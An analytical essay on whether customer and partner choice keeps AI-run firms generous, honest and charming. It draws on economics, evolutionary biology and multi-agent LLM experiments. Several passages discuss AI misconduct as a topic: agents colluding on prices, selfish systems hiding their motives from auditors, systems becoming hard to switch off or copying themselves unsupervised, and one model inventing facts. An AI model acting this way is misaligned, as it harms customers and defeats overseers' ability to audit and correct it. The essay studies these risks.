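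Allies may also learn something about a firm's strength from its generosity. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001) proposed in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation* that cooperation can evolve as an honest signal of someone's quality as a mate, coalition partner or competitor. By the same reasoning, a firm that stays generous through a bad month gives a supplier some evidence that it will survive the year, but only if a weak firm could not afford to do the same. Andon Market has been able to offer free coffee while losing money because it has a backer, so a supplier can learn little about the shop's health from the coffee.

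In Nesse's account, people want a partner who is generous to them, not necessarily to everyone. Customers and suppliers would therefore each select for good treatment of their own group, and a firm that needed both would have to treat both well. But a neighbour who puts up with the firm's delivery vans has no custom to withdraw, and would have to rely on customers or allies caring enough to leave on the neighbour's behalf.

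### When a costly trait pays for itself

An attractive trait can survive without charity if it brings in enough extra sales. Suppose a firm sells *Q* items at a margin of *m* each, earning *mQ*. Generous refunds would cost it *c* per sale. If they raised sales by a fraction *g*, the firm would earn (*m* − *c*)(1 + *g*)*Q*, so refunds are profitable when *g* is greater than *c*/(*m* − *c*). With a margin of $10 and a cost of $2, sales must rise by more than 2/8, or 25 percent. Rent and other fixed costs don't affect this threshold, because the firm pays them either way.

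| Cost of the trait per sale | Extra sales needed with a $10 margin | Extra sales needed with a $4 margin |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 11% | 33% |
| $2 | 25% | 100% |
| $3 | 43% | 300% |

Thin margins make attractive traits such as generosity much harder to sustain. If a firm makes $4 on each sale and gives up $2 of that to be generous to customers, it has to double its sales to earn the same total profit.

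The extra sales can come from existing customers. If the average customer buys ten times before leaving and better treatment raises that to thirteen, sales rise by 30 percent. Customers can also bear part of the cost. If they will pay $1 more per item, the firm in the first example makes $9 on each sale instead of $8 and needs only 11 percent more sales.

AI could make some attractive traits cheaper. An ordinary shop has to pay someone to listen patiently to a long complaint, whereas an AI agent can do it for the price of the computing. Other traits cost money to create but almost nothing to reuse. If a playful style of service costs $2,000 to develop and each sale brings in $10, the owner needs 200 extra sales to recover the money. That is 20 percent more for a shop with 1,000 sales but only 2 percent more for a chain with 10,000. But a stingy firm can afford cheap traits too, so a customer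 could infer little from a patient manner about whether the refund will arrive.

Once rivals copy the trait, the firm that introduced it loses its advantage, but the trait may still last. Suppose every café in a town has adopted it and now makes $8 per sale instead of $10. A café that drops it makes $10 again but loses some customers. Since 80 sales at $10 bring in as much as 100 at $8, the café earns less if dropping the trait drives away more than 20 percent of its sales. In that case, the cafés are like the shadowbirds with long tails, because each would do better if none had the trait but worse if it gave the trait up alone.

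Competing cafés would all gain if they gave up generous refunds together, and using the same AI could make this easier. *An Economy of AI Agents* raises the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a company sells agents to many competitors and those agents keep prices above the competitive level. Agents could coordinate on stingy refunds in the same way.

Only evidence can show how strongly customers would respond to an AI-run firm's generosity. The Stockholm café's poor sales are a discouraging early sign, but Mona has made too many mistakes for the café to be a fair test of friendliness.

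### AI under domestication

People buy from AI-run firms, and they also decide which AI systems to build and keep. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this point to answer Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition would select for selfish AI. They accept that AI development meets the three minimal conditions for natural selection that Ryan lists.

Dogs meet the same conditions, and many breeds are the opposite of selfish. Breeders selected them for meekness and obedience, and often killed dangerous dogs or kept them from breeding. The result of selection therefore depends on what the selectors want. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI and conclude that it was still domesticated when they wrote, because people decided which systems to develop, release and withdraw.

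Boudry and Friederich think customers' choices can keep AI attractive to people even in a competitive market. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition would erode its safety, but it became one of the safest energy sources, and flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. They acknowledge that both industries were also strictly regulated and faced heavy liability for accidents. The examples show that competition need not make a technology less safe, but they don't show that customers' choices would have been enough without those rules.

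Domestication also does not guarantee a pleasant result. People have bred fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich note that an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. An owner who wants a merciless debt collector can likewise select for one.

Customers also differ from most breeders because they rarely have a result in mind. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed just by favouring the animals they like. An investor who compares AI managers before installing one in twenty shops is selecting methodically, while someone buying a sandwich is selecting unconsciously. Many such purchases could produce a kind of firm that no customer intended. Boudry and Friederich add that a company can beat its rivals by manipulating consumers as well as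 by satisfying them.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance depends on people staying in control of copying. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, they would resemble animals that have gone feral. If the copies also varied and competed for money and computing power, Boudry and Friederich expect selection to favour systems that preserve themselves, seek dominance and resist being switched off. They think highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own development and so avoid blind selection. Customers' preferences would then count only if the systems cared about those preferences.

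Control can also be partial. House cats are at best half domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. Skyfall's Steve is like a cat in one way, because it picks which of its own customer emails to reuse. Its owners could check each change themselves, but that would take time the system is supposed to save.

### Artificial agents that choose partners

Researchers have let artificial agents choose their partners since the 1990s. *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, an early example, reports that letting agents choose and refuse partners can significantly change how a simulated population evolves. One of the project's original aims was to understand the spread of AIDS by modeling how people choose sexual partners.

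Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested agents that learn by trial and error in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 4 while its partner got nothing. Each agent tried to maximise its own points. Before playing, it saw every other agent's most recent move and picked a partner, who could not refuse. When the researchers paired the agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect every time.

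Partner choice led to cooperation, but slowly. At first the agents mostly defected. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had become better at picking partners that had cooperated, but they did so to exploit them. Cooperators still got to play more games, and from about 5,000 episodes agents increasingly learned to defect against exploiters. By 10,000 episodes, 90 percent of the agents picked as partners had cooperated in their previous game. After 15,000, a clear majority of games ended in mutual cooperation.

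Customers can exploit a generous firm in the same way, for example by wearing a dress once and returning it for a refund. The simulation needed agents that punished exploiters, but punishing made an agent less likely to be picked. Agents saw only the most recent move, so one that had just punished an exploiter looked like an exploiter itself. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and, for a time, earned the most, while relying on others to do the punishing. An AI-run shop that refuses a dishonest return could lose customers in the same way if reviewers see only the refusal.

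Other work on simple agents supports the same conclusion. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) summarises theoretical and empirical studies in which cutting ties with defectors, or favouring cooperators when forming new ties, greatly increased cooperation.

Language models bring habits from their training and can talk about one another. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, ran 20 agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Some began with a preference for the common good and others put themselves first. The agents formed opinions of those they met, gossiped about them and decided whether to keep or cut each connection. They faced a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary scheme to save energy, and an investment game in which one agent could break its promise about sharing the proceeds.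 The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and measured cooperation over the last five rounds:

| What the agents had | Prisoner's Dilemma | Saving energy | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputations and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation accounted for most of the difference, and agents with bad reputations ended up isolated. But the researchers did not test agents that had reputations and no control over their connections. The agents might have cooperated to protect their reputations even if nobody could have left them, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of choice and reputation.

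Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, show that reputation can greatly increase cooperation even without partner choice. They paired agents at random, and no pair met twice. One agent could take a loss to give the other a larger gain, and the recipient then told the whole group how the first agent had behaved. Agents could refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation. Across eight language models, agents helped 60 to 100 percent of the time with this gossip and 0 to 36 percent without it.

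In the theory behind this experiment, whether a good reputation is worth keeping depends on how much agents value the future. Cooperation can last when they value the next round at least *c*/*b* as much as the present one, where *c* is what the helper gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. If the helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 5, the next round has to count for at least a fifth as much as the present one. When the game had a known last round, the models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to help, even with gossip. A firm that expects to close next month has a similarly weak reason to protect its reputation. The 77-hour businesses in Andon Labs' test may therefore be weak evidence of how the same models would treat customers over a three-year lease.

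*CoopEval* (2026) is less encouraging about reputation. It tests six language models on four social dilemmas and finds that recent models consistently defect when they play only once. It also compares four ways to encourage cooperation: repeated play, reputation, contracts that make payments depend on the outcome, and mediators to whom players can hand over their decisions. Contracts and mediators were the most effective among capable models. This supports the case for refund policies, which a firm can put in a contract, but not for warmth or play, which have to rely on reputation and repeat business.

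In most of these experiments, being chosen changes how agents behave but does not produce new agents. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents choose mates and reproduce. One agent proposes, and the other looks at its attributes, resources and vitality before accepting or refusing. Their offspring gets the average of the parents' attributes, with some random variation. The chooser uses 12 units of food to reproduce and the proposer uses 6, in imitation of the unequal investment that Trivers described. The design rewards agents for accumulating resources, because choosers can take wealth as a sign of quality. Choosers who can see a partner's wealth more easily than its conduct may select for wealth, even if they would have preferred something else.

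### What customers can see of a firm's character

One objection is that customers choose products and never see a firm's character. Customers could not see Gemini's invented birth dates, for example. If customers cannot tell good firms from bad ones, they reward both.

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens when people choose between human and AI partners. Its three studies had 975 participants. In each round, a player could send a question to two candidates, then either keep 10 points or invest them in one of the two. The investment tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how much of the 30 points to give back. Some candidates were people and others were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

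In the first study, the bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people 11.4. Players did not know which was which, and they chose bots 41 percent of the time and people 45 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. They could have identified the bots by their messages, which were more than twice as long as people's. A player who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95 percent of the rounds that included one. But players gave the human candidates some of the credit for the bots' generosity, and expected less of the bots because people had disappointed them.

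In the second study, some players saw labels that identified the bots. In the first two rounds, these players chose bots 36 percent of the time and people 53 percent. By the second half of the game they had learned from experience, and chose bots 54 percent of the time and people 39 percent. The third study had 18 rounds instead of 10, and players came to favour bots even without labels. But without labels, they also grew more likely to keep their points rather than invest.

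So people can learn to recognise a generous AI system if they know what they are dealing with and deal with it repeatedly. The experiment doesn't show that their choices make AI more generous, because the bots could not learn during the game. The human candidates could adapt, and in the second study they responded to losing business by giving back less. Jiang and colleagues suggest one reason is that players met candidates anonymously, so a generous person improved the reputation of human candidates in general and gained little personally. If customers come to see all AI-run shops as alike, a generous shop will have the same problem.

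A brand helps because it links good conduct to one firm. Customers who like how a firm treated them can find it again and recommend it by name, so the firm benefits from having treated them well. But this works only if the firm's behaviour stays stable, and customers may need several bad experiences before they notice that a model update has changed it. A firm could reduce this risk by announcing model changes in advance, although that would also give customers a reason to reconsider buying from it.

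Audits can cover conduct that customers never encounter. Airline passengers cannot inspect an engine, but Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete by publishing their safety records and investigating accidents thoroughly. Pan Am's security failures became public after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. An AI-run firm could be easier to audit than an airline if it kept a complete record of what its agents did. An auditor could then search every form and invoice for false statements, which would be impractical for human staff's conversations.

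A test is less reliable if the AI system knows what the testers want. Boudry and Friederich agree that an already selfish system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its motives, but they reply that this objection presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Even so, an auditor would do better to examine records of ordinary business than to rely on a staged test. Owners can already see those records, but customers will learn what they contain only if owners publish them, or if regulators or important allies insist.

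## The case that competition removes costly traits even when partners like them

Customers can like something about a firm without paying for it. They may admire a bookshop's window display and then order the book more cheaply elsewhere. Some people therefore doubt that partner choice will keep AI-run firms attractive. They expect firms that spend money on generosity, play or beauty to lose business to firms that don't, even if most customers would miss these traits.

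### Agents with hobbies

An early version of the argument is about minds rather than businesses. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers and hire mental skills from outside. A mind might use one module for arithmetic, another to put its thoughts into words and a third to manage its personal life. Minds that preferred to do these things themselves would be less efficient, and over time the outsourcers would outcompete them. The result could be a rich and highly organised world with nobody conscious in it.

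In Bostrom's other scenario, the winners stay conscious but have no fun. A taste for humour, art, friendship and sport was useful to our ancestors, but an agent that never stops working might earn more than one that stops to play. Bostrom argues that people have no good reason to assume competition will preserve what they value, though he doesn't predict either outcome.

Agents with hobbies could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive in the same numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrinks. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the winners would use up resources that could have supported better lives. A shrinking share may matter less to customers. If AI-run chains take 95 percent of a city's coffee trade and a few charming cafés keep the rest, a customer who lives near one of those cafés loses very little.

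Bostrom adds that agents who expect to lose may give up their hobbies before any rival overtakes them. The owner of an AI-run shop could cut generous refunds after hearing that a cheaper competitor plans to open nearby. This might be a mistake, because the refunds could have been bringing in more than they cost, but customers would still lose them.

### Display as a defence

Bostrom considered whether display might protect these traits. One explanation for why people joke, dance and write poetry is that it gives others hard-to-fake evidence of ability or resources. Play might then survive because of what it reveals about the player, even if it produces nothing. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that play would survive this way.

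One objection to expecting display among AI-run firms is that much of the display in nature serves to win mates, whereas advanced minds might reproduce by copying themselves. Partner choice answers this objection, because display needs only someone who chooses, and that need not be a mate. American coot parents and older lazuli buntings, for example, favour certain plumage in birds they aren't choosing as mates. An AI-run firm would be chosen by customers, investors and allies.

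Audits are a more serious problem. Bostrom points out that professional lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to designer suits and Rolex watches. A good audit is hard to fake, but an honest borrower can pass one for much less than the price of the watch. Suppose a shop spends $1,500 a month on free coffee, partly to show suppliers that it is financially sound. If a $200 audit would convince them, the shop no longer needs the coffee for that purpose. The audits that would help customers find honest AI-run firms could therefore make some attractive traits redundant.

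Partner choice doesn't protect a costly trait that partners value only as information, because they will get that information from the cheapest reliable source. The trait is less vulnerable when partners value the display itself. For example, an audience would still want to hear a comedian's jokes even if an auditor had certified that the comedian was funny.

Bostrom also warns that costly displays may be worthless in themselves. At potlatches, ceremonies of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Future minds might send signals more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song. Partner choice doesn't protect against this either, because partners who want proof that a firm has money to spare may accept a marble lobby that nobody enjoys as readily as a garden.

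### The dream time

The economist Robin Hanson thinks costly traits look safer than they are because the present is unusually forgiving. *Dreamtime Drift*, a post by Hanson, repeats a claim from a 2009 essay that rich people have "larger buffers of wealth to cushion our mistakes". They can live long and happily while acting on values that don't help them leave descendants. Hanson called this period the "dream time".

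Hanson expected it to end because some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community with very large families, grow much faster than others. In a passage that *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze* quotes, he argues that such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and push incomes down towards subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. According to *On Evolved Values*, with enough selection, descendants of any kind, biological or artificial, should come to value simply having more descendants. The equivalent firm would care only about growth.

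A taste for charm may depend on wealth. In *Dreamtime Social Games*, Hanson argues that people admire hunters during a famine and warriors during a war, but that people in secure societies give more status to beauty, wit and likability. For example, people say they choose lawyers who win cases, but mostly go by the prestige of the lawyers' institutions. Customers who enjoy a playful shop in a good year might therefore prefer a dull, dependable one in a bad year. Hanson supports his argument with examples, including Versailles and Google, rather than measurements, and the essays give no date for the end of the dream time.

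Firms can lose their slack much sooner than whole societies. Suppose a café sells 1,000 cups of coffee a month, makes $3 on each and pays $2,000 in rent and other fixed costs. Its profit is $1,000, so the owner can spend $500 on live music even if it attracts nobody. New cafés then open nearby until each sells about 667 cups and just breaks even. The music now has to bring in 167 extra sales, a rise of 25 percent, or the café will lose money.

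AI could speed this up, because an owner who sees a profitable café can open another run by a copy of an existing AI manager. The Stockholm café has slack of another kind, since its backer covers the losses. Slack can let a firm keep traits that bring in no money and that it would otherwise lose.

### Why competition might reward selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, goes further and argues that competition will reward harmful traits. He calls an AI system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own design at others' expense, whether or not it intends to. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate with him sooner.

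Hendrycks expects companies to give AI agents broad goals along with limits on how to pursue them. A responsible company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one might tell its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and also break the law when that looks profitable, so it will usually earn more and rivals will copy it. Companies will also check their agents less as months go by without an obvious mistake. Some developers may build unselfish agents, but Hendrycks thinks the selfish ones will outcompete them.

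Suppose, for example, that an illegal hidden charge brings an AI-run firm $10,000 a year, and the firm has a 5 percent chance each year of being caught and fined $50,000. The expected fine is $2,500 a year, so on average the firm makes $7,500 more than an honest rival. If the chance of being caught rose to 20 percent, the expected fine would cancel the gain.

The calculation leaves out how partners respond. If customers can tell which firm has the stricter limits, the honest firm may win enough business to make up the $7,500. An agent with fewer options can then do better than one with more, because customers have less to fear from it. The agent with looser limits has a clear advantage only where customers can't see the difference or don't care.

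In one of Hendrycks's own examples, customers rejected a poor product. Microsoft gave its Internet Explorer browser a privileged position, and users could not remove it. But they kept running into errors and broken pages, and many switched to rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. However, this example involves visible faults, and users would not have noticed a hidden charge.

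Hendrycks notes that people may adopt an AI system because it is useful or only because it seems useful. People who train AI systems by rewarding answers they believe to be true can reward false answers that match their own mistakes. Customers who reward a firm for seeming generous have the same problem. Their choices may remove openly selfish firms while favouring those that hide their selfishness well.

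A firm can also keep customers by making it hard to leave. Hendrycks expects AI systems that are hard to switch off to outlast those that are easy to remove. An AI bookkeeper could keep its contract even if the client dislikes it, because nobody else knows how to run the client's books. The client would have no alternative, like a resident fish with access to only one cleaning station.

Hendrycks doesn't think reciprocity will protect people for long. People cooperate with one another because they expect something back, but they rarely cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. People might have just as little to offer AI systems far more capable than they are, and those systems might then cooperate only among themselves. An AI-run shop that depends on customers' money still has a reason to cooperate with people, provided they have money to spend.

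The evidence so far is too thin to show which way selection is going. In Andon Labs' three-day trial, Claude was both more honest than Gemini and far better at selling, but nothing shows that the two are connected. Boudry and Friederich's comparison with dog breeding offers some hope even in a ruthless market, but only if the people selecting notice the traits that matter.

### What a partner gains if it is not a mate

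The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that mate choice helped to shape human virtue. In *Sexual Selection for Moral Virtues* (2007), he argues that non-sexual partner choice has a more limited effect because it can shape virtue only through concrete benefits to the chooser.

The limit arises because a mate can provide genetic benefits that other partners can't. A peahen can benefit from a peacock's good genes through her chicks, but a landlord gains nothing from a tenant's genes. The landlord benefits only if the tenant does something useful, such as paying the rent on time and looking after the building.

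Partner choice may therefore reward reliability but not charm. A hospital that buys gloves from an AI-run supplier needs the right gloves on the right day. It has no reason to pay extra for witty emails unless they indicate that the supplier is competent. Even then, the hospital could learn more from the supplier's delivery records. Bostrom makes this point about audits.

A world of dependable firms would be better than the one Hendrycks fears, but it could have very little play or beauty in it.

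### Honest dealing without a taste for honesty

A market may produce reliable firms even if nobody in it values honesty. In *Building trust by wasting time*, Bergstrom, Kerr and Lachmann (2006) asked why animals court for days during a short breeding season, and why companies spend so long negotiating contracts that may give them little legal protection. Biologists and economists usually answer that the time helps partners assess each other. Bergstrom and colleagues suggest that wasting time can also make cheating unprofitable.

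In their model, one player decides whether to trust another, as when a customer first chooses whether to deal with a supplier. If the supplier is honest, each gains 2. If it cheats, it gains 3 and the customer loses 1. In a single meeting the supplier does better by cheating, so the customer does better by staying away, and neither gains anything.

Now suppose they can deal repeatedly, and the customer leaves after being cheated. Suppliers have no reputations, so the next customer doesn't know about the cheating. A cheating supplier's only penalty is the time it takes to find a new customer. If a round of business takes *t*<sub>2</sub> days and replacing a customer takes *t*<sub>1</sub> days, an honest supplier earns 2/*t*<sub>2</sub> per day in the long run, and one that always cheats earns 3/(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>). Honesty is more profitable when *t*<sub>1</sub> is greater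 than half of *t*<sub>2</sub>.

Suppose a round of business lasts 10 days, and a supplier earns 3 by cheating or 2 by being honest. If the supplier can replace a customer in 2 days, cheating earns 3/12, or 0.25 per day, and honesty earns only 2/10, or 0.20. Customers should therefore refuse to deal. But if custom requires 4 days of meetings before any new relationship, replacing a customer takes 6 days, and cheating earns 3/16, or about 0.19 per day. An honest supplier goes through the meetings once, so the time they take becomes negligible over a long relationship.

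| Days needed to replace a customer | Daily earnings from cheating | Daily earnings from honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The meetings deter cheating because a cheat must repeat them with each new partner, so they don't have to reveal anything about the supplier. Bergstrom and colleagues think people may later come to see these customs as values like loyalty, but selfish traders could follow the customs without holding the values.

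In the model, an honest relationship can last forever. If each round instead carries a one-in-five chance that the relationship ends by accident, honest suppliers must sometimes find new customers too. Honesty is then the better choice only if replacing a customer takes more than about seven days, rather than five.

Bergstrom and colleagues argue that each customer has a selfish reason to insist on the delay, because skipping it would tempt the supplier to cheat. That seems doubtful if only a few customers skip it. The supplier has already sat through the meetings with its present customer, so the prospect of more meetings with the next one is what deters it from cheating. A lone customer who skips the meetings is therefore as safe as the others. In the example with four days of meetings, cheating becomes profitable once more than a quarter of customers skip them. Each customer who skips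 them weakens the deterrent a little for everyone, unless cheats can seek out such customers, who would then bear the losses themselves.

AI-run suppliers might also get around the delay. In the model, each supplier deals with one customer at a time, but an AI system could hold preliminary meetings with a thousand at once. A payment that the supplier can't recover might deter cheating better than a delay. In the example with no meetings, the payment would have to exceed 0.6 units per new customer, which is what an honest supplier earns in three days.

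Such a payment could be a gift to the customer, but customers may collect generous gifts and leave. Bergstrom and colleagues cite models in which the best gifts are expensive to give and worth little to receive. The same reasoning can explain costly advertising and lavish showrooms, because a firm can't get the money back if it closes. Free coffee would be a poor choice by this standard, since people can drink it and buy nothing. Honest dealing could therefore survive in a market that selects against gifts people enjoy. A beautiful showroom might still last, because visitors can enjoy it without taking it away.

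### When enjoyment is the benefit

A good reply to Miller's limit on partner choice is that whatever choosers enjoy is itself a benefit to them. A customer who laughs at a shop's jokes benefits, just as a female scorpionfly does when a male brings her an insect. People pay for concerts and holidays even when all they get is a good time. The preference for warm AI partners in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* also suggests that people want more than reliability.

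Bostrom anticipated a version of this reply, in which people who value play and inner life can spend their own money on them, and the market should supply as much as they want. He doubted this would be enough, partly because powerful rivals might take the money by force or through unfair laws, and partly because people's values might change. People may also choose not to pay for something they can enjoy for free.

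Suppose a café's concerts in a public square cost $1,000 a month, and each of 1,000 residents would pay up to $3 a month to keep them, or $3,000 in total. But anyone can listen without buying the café's coffee, so residents can buy cheaper coffee across the road and still hear the music. If most of them do this, the café has to stop the concerts, and everyone is worse off. If the café had held the concerts indoors for 400 regular customers, it could have covered the cost by charging each of them an extra $2.50 a month. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve a trait if only the people who pay for it can enjoy it.

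The enjoyment must also be large enough to affect what people buy. If playful service adds $2 to the price of a meal and customers would pay only 50 cents for it, they can like it and still eat elsewhere. Some customers will pay more than others, so a few playful restaurants may survive among many plain ones, which is the milder of Bostrom's two kinds of defeat.

Customers must also enjoy the trait itself, not a cheaper imitation. A joke that makes people laugh has given them what they wanted, whoever or whatever wrote it. But someone who enjoys feeling that a firm cares about them may get the same feeling from a firm that only seems to care, at least until something goes wrong. Rewarding enjoyment may therefore work better for play and beauty than for generosity, whose value depends largely on what the firm does later.

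Finally, the person who enjoys the trait has to be the one who chooses. A company's purchasing manager might pick a canteen supplier for 300 employees and never eat there. The manager gets the blame if costs rise but hears little about whether employees enjoy the food. Good food would be more likely to survive if the employees could choose among three canteens every day.

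## The case that choice survives but the preferences stop being human

AI-run firms could go on competing to please whoever chooses them, and partner choice would still shape the firms, even if the choosers became AI systems or people who no longer want what people want today. Caterers already compete to please a purchasing manager who picks a canteen and never eats there. A café might drop its live music because AI buyers ignore it, and spend the money on whatever they do notice.

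### Why markets serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. Its economic argument starts with wages, which most people earn and spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, so firms do well by making things people want. If AI does more of the work, people will earn a smaller share of all income and their tastes will direct a smaller share of spending. AI systems would also take over many decisions about what to buy and where to invest.

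*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a later post defending the paper, makes the general argument that economies and states serve people mostly because people are useful to them, so people should expect worse service once AI is more useful than they are.

People could become richer than they are today and still control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people would struggle to afford necessities. A charming café might survive relative disempowerment because its customers would have more to spend, but most firms would be adapting to choosers other than people. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme version in which robots become the main consumers as well as the main producers, and the stock market mostly reflects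 industries in which robots serve robots.

This can happen even if the machines don't want anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both goods for people and new machines. Suppose each machine produces 5 units of output before it wears out, and a replacement takes 1 unit. An efficient machine replaces itself and leaves 4 units for people. If a programming error makes some machines build 1.1 successors on average, their numbers grow by 10 percent a round relative to the others, and people get only 3.9 units from each.

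If buyers can read a machine's program, they pay less for the faulty ones, which then die out. If buyers can measure a machine's output only imperfectly, they can miss small errors. A smaller error gives a machine a smaller advantage in multiplying, but the market's penalty shrinks faster. For instance, halving the error might halve the advantage but cut the penalty to a quarter. Some errors are therefore always small enough to spread. Ely and Szentes find that in the only stable outcome, machines make only machines and people consume nothing, although people want goods as much as ever.

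Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests modifying the model to include rising costs, which would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying, and a wider range of contracts between people and machines. The model also leaves out most of partner choice. Its consumers want only more goods and cannot stay with a supplier they have learned to trust.

### Would people keep the money?

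*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people can lose their wages without losing their income. People own the capital, so they would receive the profits that AI produces, and AI systems could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. Firms would then still court human customers, but only a small fraction of humanity would own much capital. According to the post, such a concentration of power is more likely than the disempowerment of everyone. In that case, firms might court wealthy customers as much as ever but have little reason to court poorer ones.

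*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* compares people with the European aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, landowners held most of the capital and controlled politics. But much of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and most of the growth went to newcomers. People who own shares in today's companies could similarly miss out on the companies that AI makes possible. One commenter objects that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average, and another replies that this counts only the families that survived.

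Ownership can also become a formality. *Also very rough response*, which defends Kulveit and colleagues, points out that Britain's tax office collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say in how the government spends it. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live off their capital would rely heavily on the state's goodwill.

Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking can organise and resist. Their beliefs about AI can also matter as much as what AI does, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank. For example, customers might boycott shops that cater to AI buyers, or demand a law that keeps a person in charge of large purchases.

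Even if people kept their money, firms could stop serving the preferences people have today. People might hand their choices to AI systems that have their own preferences (delegation). Sellers might find stimuli that sway people for reasons unrelated to their interests (exploitation). Or choosers with some preferences might gain resources while choosers with other preferences lose them (replacement).

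### Delegation

*An Economy of AI Agents* calls an AI system that shops for someone a "proxy consumer". A person who asks a proxy consumer to book a nice restaurant can't list everything that makes a restaurant nice, so the agent fills the gaps with preferences it acquired in training. It might favour places with detailed websites over a noisy family restaurant the user would have loved.

One such mistake spoils an evening, but if many agents make the same mistake, prices and products can stop reflecting what people want. Suppose 1,000 AI buyers each misjudge the value of a café's music by $1, with an equal chance of erring in either direction. Their average error will usually be only a few cents, so the café still learns roughly what its customers want. But if all 1,000 run on a model that undervalues music by $1, the errors don't cancel. The café may then stop the music even though its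 customers would have paid for it.

*An Economy of AI Agents* describes a model in which agents' distorted choices push prices down by enough to leave customers better off despite the mistakes. But charm may be especially hard to delegate, because it depends on many qualities. In a model by Liang, people can send AI copies of themselves to look for a partner among an unlimited number of other copies. When enough qualities matter, even small errors in the copies make this worse than meeting just two people in person.

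People still choose their AI buyers, however, and can drop one whose purchases disappoint them. Developers therefore have a reason to build buyers that understand their users. This protects human preferences only if people notice bad choices. They will notice a dull dinner, but they probably won't notice that a café they would have liked has closed because no AI buyer recommended it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to an AI could be an improvement if the AI is trustworthy, since people are often selfish and incompetent. An agent might remember that its user always regrets buying from pushy sellers, even when the user forgets. Delegation is a problem when an agent's choices differ from what its user would want on reflection, but people's own impulsive choices can also differ from what they would want on reflection.

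### Exploitation

People who choose for themselves can still have preferences that sellers exploit. The sensory bias that draws guppies to orange males is similar. In *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* (Nautilus, 2017), Ryan calls such a preference hidden if no trait yet exists to trigger it.

Hidden preferences help an ornament get started when it makes survival harder. Suppose a mutation gives a male bird a red badge that makes him easier for hawks to see. If females are indifferent to red, the badge will probably disappear before they can evolve a taste for it. But if they already favour red, perhaps because they eat red berries, it attracts mates at once.

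Male túngara frogs add a short note, the chuck, to their whine, and the chuck seems to have spread in this way. The whine lasts about 400 milliseconds and falls from roughly 900 to 400 hertz, according to *Environmental conditions limit attractiveness of a complex sexual signal*. A chuck lasts only 10 to 20 milliseconds and is much higher, at about 2,300 hertz. Ryan and his colleague Rand added chucks to the whines of a related species, and *Development of Communication Behaviour* reports that females of that species preferred the new calls to the ones they knew.

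Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, note that females of several related species prefer complex calls whether or not their own males make them. The preference probably came before the calls. They caution that some studies of this kind ignored how closely the species were related, which can distort conclusions about their ancestors.

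Their own study allowed for this. They showed printed patterns of white dots and stripes to 95 finches from 12 species. Hungry birds directed about 61 percent of their looks at the dots, whether or not their species had dotted plumage. The preference may have begun as a way to find seeds on the ground, although 12 species are too few to be sure.

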